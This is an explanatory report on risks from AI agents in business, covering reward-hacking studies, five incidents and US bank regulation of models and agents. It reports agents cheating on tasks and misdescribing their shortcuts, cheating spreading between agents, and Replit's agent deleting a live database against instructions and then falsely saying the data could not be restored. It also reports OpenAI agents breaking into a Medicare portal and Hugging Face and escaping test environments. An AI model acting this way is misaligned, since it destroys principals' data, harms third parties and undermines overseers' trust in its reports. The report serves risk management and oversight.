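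A low success rate protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can keep sending invoices at almost no cost. If each invoice has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is about 63%. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks automated checks are better than constant requests for approval, but he worries more about prompt injection than about agents doing damage by accident.

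### Agents that cheat

An agent can also go wrong by taking a shortcut that makes a task look finished. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security firm launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the full range:

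| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. An agent in accounts payable might similarly clear a backlog by marking disputed invoices as settled.

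Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating was possible, so the figures don't predict how often agents cheat in a finance department. The estimates are also rough. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. The gap between two Google models, 8.0% against 62.8%, is much harder to dismiss. A vendor that switches models, even to another from the same developer, can therefore change a company's risk a great deal.

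Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable control. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes security tests by UK AISI, a British government institute, in which all five models took forbidden shortcuts. When asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI used another AI model to detect the cheating and treats its results as lower bounds, because that model may have missed some. A finance department should therefore check an agent's work against something the agent can't change, such as the bank's statement.

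Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so no correct program could pass it. The agents had instructions to report such a problem, not work around it. Of the agents working alone, 7% worked around it anyway. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and passed the automatic check, 94% cheated.

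Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw one in the shared record cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no labels showed whether work had passed, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted, so the spread is not inevitable. But companies often run many copies of one model, and if that model imitates cheats, one copy's shortcut could become common practice. For example, an agent that pays invoices might get a mismatched one through by altering the delivery record. If the system then marks the invoice "matched" in a log that the other agents read, some of them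 may start altering delivery records too. This would change the risk register's entry for failures of internal control, which is often based on the assumption that several people are unlikely to break the same rule at once.

Vaid's results also suggest some remedies. When one agent in a team of six had cheated and nothing in the record showed that its work had passed, 61 of 80 agents copied it. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent and to 2 with two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, so companies should check work before they mark it as done. Starting each job with a fresh agent may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on the next problem in the same conversation, but this effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

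### Shared faults, suppliers and owners

Copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes, so an update could make every office misread credit notes in the same week. The risk register's entry for processing errors should include this scenario. A company can limit the damage by trying each update in one office first.

Dependence on one supplier changes the entries for third-party risk and business continuity. If the model behind the payment agent is unavailable for 40 hours, 2,000 invoices pile up, and a company that no longer employs payables clerks has nobody to process them.

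A supplier can also change a customer's controls. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new coding sessions on several of its plans, including one for teams. Users who had already chosen a setting kept it, and Anthropic gave enterprise administrators more time to review the change. If a small software firm had told its insurer that an employee approved every command, that statement could have become false on August 14 without anyone at the firm deciding anything. The entry in the firm's risk register would also have been wrong, even though, on Anthropic's evidence, the change may well have made the firm safer.

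Every entry needs an owner, so unclear ownership affects them all, and it costs the most while a fault is still running. If the finance department thinks only the technology department may switch off the agent that makes payments, and the technology department wants to call the vendor first, every hour they spend deciding costs another €25,000.

### When agents lower the risk

People also pay the wrong supplier, so none of this shows that a company is safer with people doing the work. The right comparison is between the agent's error rate and that of the staff it would replace, including any colleague who checks their work. If clerks got 2% of the 10,000 invoices wrong and a colleague caught half of the mistakes, the company would lose €50,000, the same as with the unreviewed agent. If the colleague caught fewer, the agent would be the safer choice. Comparable published figures for clerks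 are hard to find, but a company can count the errors in its own past payments before it introduces the agent.

Software checks more consistently over a day than people do. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and did as well late in a session as early on. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that it had allowed. Adding the testers' judgement would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. In the invoice example, a check that caught 89% of errors would reduce the loss to €5,500, less than with the alert clerk. The check might do worse in practice if it used the same model as the agent and had the same blind spots. Even in the study, as Willison points out, the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

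Anthropic also had a model grade coding sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

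An agent can also find duplicates by comparing each new invoice with every earlier one, which a clerk can't do in 72 seconds. If the company keeps full logs, an auditor can see which documents the agent read before it made a payment, whereas a clerk may not remember. A consistent fault can be easier to deal with than scattered human mistakes, because once someone finds it, the company can search for every payment it affected and correct the cause once.

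An agent can have a lower average loss than the staff it replaces and still expose the company to a much larger loss in a single week. A tired clerk might make a hundred different mistakes in a month, but is very unlikely to send 2,000 payments in a row to the wrong accounts. Tight limits can reduce that risk while keeping the average loss low. For example, a company might let the agent pay only invoices under €1,000, from suppliers it has paid before and to accounts it has already confirmed, and leave the rest to its clerks. In the million-euro example, the payment system would have blocked most of the payments because nobody had confirmed the accounts.

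## What has happened when company software acted on its own?

In 2012, a trading firm lost about $10 million a minute through software with no AI in it, far more than the €25,000 an hour that the invented company in the invoice example lost when its agent paid the wrong accounts. The public record of that case and four later ones, the most recent from 2026, shows what the software could do and what the people in charge believed about it. The cases also allow a rough test of whether misunderstanding the software caused the harm, or whether missing controls and bad incentives explain it just as well.

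### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges and other trading venues without a person approving each one. SMARS failed on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in unusual detail.

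The trouble started with an old function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Two years later, it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new software meant to replace the old code. The new software reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new software. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

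When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server ran Power Peg without a working counter, so it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

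From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares then built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. Knight's main risk screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already.

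Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's leaders had reason to think they were safe. In 2011, the compliance department led a review that concluded the firm's controls met a new SEC rule for brokers with direct access to the markets. The review mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked. It didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements, the chief executive signed a certificate, believing that it confirmed the firm's compliance. Because of a drafting error the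 chief executive didn't notice, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, limits and incident response plans. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. SEC (2013) called the case the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had already merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

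### Zillow Offers

Zillow's website estimates what American homes are worth. If it values a $400,000 home at $420,000, a visitor can ignore the figure and Zillow loses nothing. In 2018, the company started Zillow Offers, which used price models to buy homes, then renovated and resold them. If Zillow offered $20,000 too much for a home, it could now lose that money. Owners are also more likely to accept offers that are too high than offers that are too low, so a company that buys this way tends to buy the homes it has overvalued.

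The software didn't buy homes by itself. Originally, pricing analysts contributed to each offer, and employees managed the purchases. But Zillow was now using a price estimate it had first offered as information for visitors as the basis for spending its own money, and that spending grew quickly. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. The balance sheet in Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* shows its inventory rising from $491 million to $3.76 billion in nine months.

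On November 2, 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It took a loss of about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). Zillow could stop making offers, but it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mostly on homes already under contract. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

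Three months later, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the homes faster and on better terms than it had projected. Its forecast for the closure had also been wrong, this time by being too pessimistic.

Investors who are suing Zillow blame its managers more than its model. According to their complaint, as a US district court summarised it in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the company had fallen behind its competitors and wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month. In a programme called Project Ketchup, purchasing managers allegedly raised the algorithm's prices by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter, and Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand were responsible. The investors also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay and that many contractors then turned down work, so unrenovated homes piled up.

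The $304 million loss was about 7.5% of the inventory's value before Zillow wrote it down. This is close to the largest increase managers allegedly made, so those increases could explain a good part of the loss if managers applied them widely. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date of September 2027.

### Air Canada's chatbot

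On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page where the airline stated the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week and didn't get the discount.

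In February 2023, 89 days after the conversation, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon but still wouldn't pay the difference in fare. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the company responsible for everything on its website (Rivers, 2024). Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

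Tribunal member Rivers wrote that Air Canada was, in effect, arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The case is famous because the airline supposedly said this itself, but the words are Rivers's. An employee represented the airline, parts of its response were boilerplate, and it didn't explain why it thought it wasn't liable. None of this shows what Air Canada's directors believed about AI.

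Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation was a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have used older technology, perhaps returning text that an employee had written. Nothing in the ruling suggests it could change a booking or pay a refund. In that respect it was closer to a prediction service than to an agent. But a customer decided whether to rely on its answer, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

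The amount was tiny for an airline, but a chatbot can give the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. If a thousand customers had relied on that answer and each lost as much as Moffatt did, the damages would have come to about C$650,000.

### Replit's coding agent

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent several days building an application with the agent and posted about it on X. Lemkin told the agent not to make any more changes without permission. It then ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

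When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had broken the instruction and that the old data could not be restored. The second claim was false and Lemkin recovered the records, but another customer might have believed the agent and given up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund. He also announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, and was working on a mode in which customers could plan changes with the agent without letting it carry them out.

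No court or regulator examined the incident, so the public account comes from the customer and the company, who largely agreed on what happened. The financial loss seems to have been small, mainly because a usable copy of the data existed.

### The Medicare data portal

An internal OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending, and Services Australia had no part in deploying it. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal.

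Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs |
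| September 10, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| September 11, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |

OpenAI explained in its email that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without a password. The model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted him saying much the same.

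The first warning came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of them. The Australian government then added to the delay. Services Australia had a security centre that operated around the clock, but it took another day and a half to notice the email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI apologised for the Medicare hack and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), examines how the government handled the breach, what AI companies should have to report, and which criminal offences might apply.

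In an earlier and more serious attack, OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, a private company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes this as the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has found. OpenAI at first treated it mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the difficulty of the tasks had led the models to use methods their developers didn't want. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs of models escaping their test environments.

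Outsiders ran the agents that affected Services Australia and Hugging Face, so the usual controls on a company's own agents, such as approval forms and limits on permissions, would not have helped. Their protection depended on fixing security flaws before an outsider's agent found them, spotting unusual activity, and reading warnings promptly. Even a company that has banned agents needs an entry in its risk register for agents that other people run.

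### Did misunderstanding cause the harm?

One way to test this is to ask whether an ordinary control would have prevented or limited the harm even if everyone's beliefs had stayed the same.

| Case | What people in charge seem to have got wrong | A control that could have helped anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | They thought the firm's controls were adequate | A second technician's check, or an automatic stop on orders |
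| Zillow Offers | They thought they could forecast prices well enough to buy at scale | A cap on the value of unsold homes |
| Air Canada | Unknown | A comparison of the chatbot's answers with the fare rules |
| Replit | The customer thought an instruction would stop the agent | A test database separate from the live one |
| Medicare portal | Unknown | Tighter limits on what an internal agent could do online, or a repaired portal |

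The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a second check and an automatic stop, and Replit adopted the separate databases. The controls for Zillow, Air Canada and the Medicare portal are inferences from the facts of each case.

The router's whole purpose was to send orders, so nobody at Knight thought it only made predictions. One of the firm's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, which stopped trading when losses passed a limit, but the router had none. Both parts of the firm were under the same chief executive, so it is hard to explain this difference by what the firm's leaders thought software was.

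The Knight case still gives some support to the idea that people misunderstood their software. The reviewers asked whether existing controls worked, but not what the router could do if it went wrong. They might have asked that if they had thought of the router as something that could spend the firm's money. Or they might have left it out because they were short of time and wanted to finish the paperwork for a new rule. The SEC's order doesn't settle which explanation is right.

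If Barton's explanation is right, Zillow's leaders were mistaken about the accuracy of their forecasts, which is what a company should check in a prediction service. They knew they were buying homes, but misjudged how much a forecasting error would cost once the company owned thousands of them. If the investors are right, growth targets mattered more than this mistake, and the managers who adjusted the algorithm's prices made the losses worse. Human review doesn't help much if the reviewer's job is to buy more homes. Under either explanation, a cap on unsold homes would have limited the damage, but also the growth Zillow wanted.

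The Air Canada case gives almost no evidence of what leaders believe about AI. An airline could have failed to check its chatbot's answers against its fare rules whether it thought of the chatbot as a colleague, a search box or a legal person.

The Replit deletion is the best evidence that business leaders misunderstand AI that acts. Lemkin treated an instruction to the agent as if it removed the agent's access, but the agent could still delete the database. However, Lemkin was an experienced software founder, and the product had let a coding agent work directly on live data. Replit's remedy is more dependable than trying to teach every customer the difference between an instruction and a permission, because it also protects customers who have never thought about it.

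The OpenAI case is the strongest evidence against the idea that better understanding leads to better control. OpenAI develops agents, and few companies can know more about them, yet its agent broke into the portal and the company took almost two months to record it. The cause was more likely weak limits on internal agents and slow review of their activity than a belief that its software only made predictions.

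Ordinary failures of testing, access and incentives can therefore explain all five cases, even if nobody misunderstood AI. Misunderstanding may still have contributed, because people who misunderstand a system may not see why it needs a control. To find out, researchers would need to know what leaders believed before each incident. The available evidence is a certificate, some statements to investors and a customer's posts, and most of the explanations were given after the incidents.

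### The failures nobody hears about

Each of these cases became public for a particular reason. Knight's trades moved share prices in front of the whole market. Zillow had to report its losses because it was a listed company. Moffatt pursued a claim of C$880 for more than a year, and Lemkin had a large audience. The Medicare breach involved a government, which released almost 100 pages of messages. A company that pays a few dozen wrong suppliers and quietly gets most of the money back has no such reason to tell anyone.

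Most of the detail about incidents is missing from the public record, even for OpenAI's agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that by September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents. Only a few of these incidents, including those involving the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, have a detailed public record. In IBM's survey, technology executives estimated an average of 54 agent incidents a year at their own organisations. Five cases in fourteen years is a very small sample by comparison, and those cases were included because they were dramatic, expensive or funny.

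The five cases also leave out the most relevant kind of system, an embedded agent doing routine work, such as paying suppliers, at an ordinary large company. Lemkin was trying out a product, and OpenAI was running its own internal agent. This gap is not evidence that agents in finance departments rarely fail, because such failures are the easiest to keep private. The sample also gives no reason to treat Knight's $460 million loss as typical.

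Published incidents also leave out successes. If a payment system blocks an agent's payment because it exceeds a limit, there is no court case or newspaper story. There is also no record of companies that lost nothing even though their directors badly misunderstood their agents. Without these cases, nobody can tell from published incidents whether companies with better-informed leaders lose less.

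A board can get better evidence from its own company by asking for every agent action that a control blocked or an employee had to reverse, including those that caused no loss. It should also ask whether the same fault could occur elsewhere. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

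## How do regulators treat models and agents?

Knight Capital's order router came under an SEC rule that requires brokers to limit the orders their systems can send to the market. US bank regulators wrote separate guidance for models, covering the estimates that software produces. An AI agent in a bank is harder to classify because it uses a model to choose an action and then takes it. In 2026, the bank regulators stated that their guidance for models doesn't cover agents, and they later published separate questions about agents. US banking therefore illustrates how regulators separate prediction from action.

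### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the older guidance. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Reserve letter that introduced it, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines a model as a method that applies theories and assumptions to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The data can include an expert's opinion, but the output must be quantitative. A fraud score clearly fits this definition, but an agent that sends a payment doesn't, or at least not obviously.

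According to the letter, model risk arises mainly because a model contains errors or because people use it wrongly or misunderstand its limitations. Bank guidance has therefore treated misunderstanding of software as a possible cause of loss since 2011, though only for software that makes estimates.

Banks had to validate each model, which means checking that it works as intended. Reviewers examined the model's design and the evidence behind it. They monitored whether changes in products, customers or markets had made it less suitable, and compared its estimates with what later happened. Banks had to give most of this work to people with no stake in the result, and review every model at least once a year.

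The letter also asked for effective challenge, which it said depends on incentives, competence and influence. The guidance suggested tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews, according to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The guidance was formally non-binding, but it referred to "supervisory expectations", so banks couldn't be sure what would happen if they ignored it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule.

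### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo compares the two versions:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | Only a "complex" one, which leaves out simple spreadsheet sums and most rule-based software |
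| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| Banks covered | No size limit at first; the FDIC later set one of $1 billion in assets, with exceptions | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Board's task | Approve model risk policies every year, directly or through delegates | None specified |
| If a bank departs from the guidance | Unclear | No criticism for that alone |

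The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI models in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. Another footnote warns that regulators may still act against unsafe or unsound practices. Banks therefore have to govern their agents without instructions from the guidance on how to do it.

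The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that informed bank chief executives of the change, repeats the exclusion but leaves out the sentence about banks' own controls. An executive who read only the bulletin could easily conclude that agents were exempt.

The new boundary can fall within a single task. Suppose a bank's agent looks up a fraud score before it releases a payment. The guidance covers the score, so specialists check its accuracy, but it doesn't cover what the agent does with the score. Agents often contain traditional models in this way, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the economic consulting firm CRA.

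The guidance also doesn't cover simple software that acts. A rule that pays every invoice under a fixed sum isn't based on statistical theory, so it isn't a model. Knight's router would probably have fallen outside the guidance for the same reason if a bank had run it.

Experts disagree about how strict the guidance is for banks that buy their models from vendors, as most buyers of agents do. CRA, which sells help with overseeing vendors' models, thinks the guidance is stricter than before, because banks must understand a vendor model's design, data and performance even when the code is secret. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell considers it less strict, because it no longer explicitly requires a plan for losing the vendor. The text seems to support the law firm, since it describes understanding the vendor's model as "sound practice", not a requirement.

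### Validating an agent like a model

Banks can still validate agents as if they were models, and many probably will, because they already have the staff and the forms. If a bank has a model that scores its customers' card payments for fraud and an agent that pays the bank's own suppliers, each of the usual checks will work reasonably well on the model but miss something about the agent.

Reviewers can judge the score's design by reading why its developers chose each input, such as the country of purchase. They can't judge the agent's steps this way, because a language model chooses them as it goes. More importantly, much of the danger lies outside the model. The agent could read invoices perfectly and still have a login that lets it change suppliers' bank details. A review of the model could easily miss this, because the permission belongs to the login.

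Testing before launch can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose that once in every 10,000 invoices, the agent pays a supplier for everything the bank has ever ordered instead of for one bill. A test of 1,000 invoices would have about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing this fault. One such mistake could cost more than all the agent's ordinary errors combined, whereas a fault that rare would hardly matter in a fraud score, where one bad estimate affects one card payment.

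Comparing estimates with outcomes is probably the best check on a prediction. If the score gives 1,000 payments a 5% chance of fraud each, about 50 should turn out to be fraudulent. If 120 do, the score is too low and the bank can correct it. The agent makes payments rather than estimates, and although the bank can compare them with invoices and delivery records afterwards, by then the money has gone. And if the agent altered a delivery record to get an invoice approved, the payment, the invoice and the record would all agree.

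Banks also compare a model's estimates with those of an alternative model. They could test the agent in a similar way by having it propose payments for a month while clerks make the real ones. This would show which invoices the agent and the clerks treat differently, but not what the agent does when the payment system refuses a payment, because the agent wouldn't be sending any.

Monitoring has to be much faster for an agent than for a model. A fraud score usually becomes less accurate gradually as criminals change their methods, so a quarterly check gives the bank time to react. The faulty agent in the invoice example lost €25,000 an hour, and a weekly check would have let the loss reach €1 million.

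Effective challenge of an agent also needs different people. A statistician can tell whether a score is biased but may not know which logins should be able to edit supplier records. The bank would need someone who knows payments and someone who knows computer security. They would need the power to stop the agent the same day, whereas a flaw in a credit model can often wait for the next version.

Model validation still has some use for agents because they make estimates as they work, such as how likely it is that two supplier records belong to the same company. The Federal Reserve's April guidance suggests that if a bank has to use a model before it has finished validating it, the bank should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Such precautions should be normal for agents, because nobody can test everything an agent might do.

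### What "super intelligence" means here

The OCC's confusingly titled *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), published on November 4, 2026, is more specific to agents. It introduces a framework for examiners, the officials who inspect banks.

The OCC now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, following an executive order published in the Federal Register on October 2. In a footnote, the OCC says the term covers the technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence, as well as their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so even a ten-year-old fraud-scoring system can count as super intelligence.

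Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than people. A director who sees "SI risk" in the board papers might therefore expect a discussion of such AI when the topic is invoice software. The name also covers both predicting and acting, which makes the difference between them harder to see.

A second footnote partly restores the distinction. It says that the April principles still apply to SI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is more relevant to generative and agentic models. The OCC also discloses that it used SI to help prepare the framework and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

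### The OCC's questions about agents

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six "pillars". The questions in the last column are examples and don't come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What it concerns | Possible question about an agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | Can it pay a supplier the bank has never paid before? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | How much could it lose before someone stops it? |
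| Control | Preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions | What prevents it from changing a supplier's bank details? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Who gets the alert at two in the morning? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Could staff pay suppliers if it were off for a week? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | When did anyone last test the payment limit? |

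A bank that had only validated the agent as a model would struggle to answer most of these.

The most important idea in the OCC's framework is that risk classification may depend on the potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. Transfer of agency seems to mean how much power the bank has given the software to decide and act. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

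By contrast, the April guidance treats a model's inherent risk as increasing with its complexity. It also excludes most rule-based software. The simple agent that the OCC used in November as its example of higher risk is therefore not a model under its April guidance.

The OCC's framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors a bank could consider when classifying a use, including how serious and reversible a decision is, how much autonomy and access the system has, how sensitive its data is, and which other systems depend on it.

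On these factors, software that drafts payments for a clerk would probably rank well below an agent that sends them, even if both used the same language model. A bank may reassess a use after a material change, such as a vendor update that lets the drafting software pay small invoices by itself.

Morrison Foerster reports that a higher tier can bring closer human involvement, and that the OCC's definition of human on the loop includes a "practical ability to intervene". A supervisor whose screen shows only yesterday's payments wouldn't meet this standard. The framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, which would address the gap in the 1,000-invoice test. It treats an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. It also covers other people's agents, such as a customer's AI assistant that logs in to the bank's website.

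The framework suggests that the board and senior management name an accountable executive and an owner for each use. Supported by a complete inventory, they would also approve systems at important stages and receive reports on incidents, exceptions to controls and significant changes. Directors would then learn what their agents had done as well as how accurate the agents were.

### No separate category and no binding rule

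The OCC says examiners should not treat SI as a separate category of risk. Banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for it, though their boards may. An agent's possible losses belong in existing categories such as operational, compliance and credit risk.

This is sensible for a single agent, because each existing entry in the risk register can have an owner who understands it. A separate "AI" entry might have let those owners ignore the agent. The OCC's position is also consistent with APRA's criticism of Australian firms for treating AI as just another technology, because the OCC still wants examiners to look for problems specific to SI.

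The weakness appears when many agents run on the same model. Suppose a bank uses one language model to pay suppliers, answer customers and review loan documents. A bad update could affect all three at once, while each department has recorded only its own share of the risk. The April guidance says it is sound practice to assess the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. The OCC's November framework says it implies no requirement to add up SI risk, although Morrison Foerster's summary mentions concentrations as something banks may report internally.

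The framework is also not binding. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no expectations for banks, and that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. But banks have good reason to read the questions their examiners may ask. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely, and that US regulators had already been asking them what limits they place on advanced AI models and how they monitor them.

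### Is this too light?

The American Banker article responding to the April guidance argues that regulators were right to stop applying the 2011 framework to language models, because it didn't fit them and was slowing down careful projects. But it objects that regulators put nothing in its place. Under the old guidance, every model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in sequence, it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. As a simple test, the article suggests asking whether a bank could name the person accountable for each of its important agents without first making a phone call.

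Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A bank that expects its insurer to pay for an agent's mistakes should check whether its policy includes this exclusion.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the flexible approach. It argues that fully validating these tools before launch is nearly impossible, because vendors keep updating them and staff find uses the developers never thought of. It adds that not using AI is also a risk. Criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software without waiting for approval, so a bank that spends a year validating its defensive tools may be less safe.

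Both arguments are good reasons not to require full validation before using every tool. They are much weaker reasons to let an agent make payments without a limit, since a bank can set and test a payment limit in its own systems without knowing how the model works. The urgency of cyber defence also has little to do with paying suppliers, where waiting a few months to use an agent mostly costs the bank clerks' wages.

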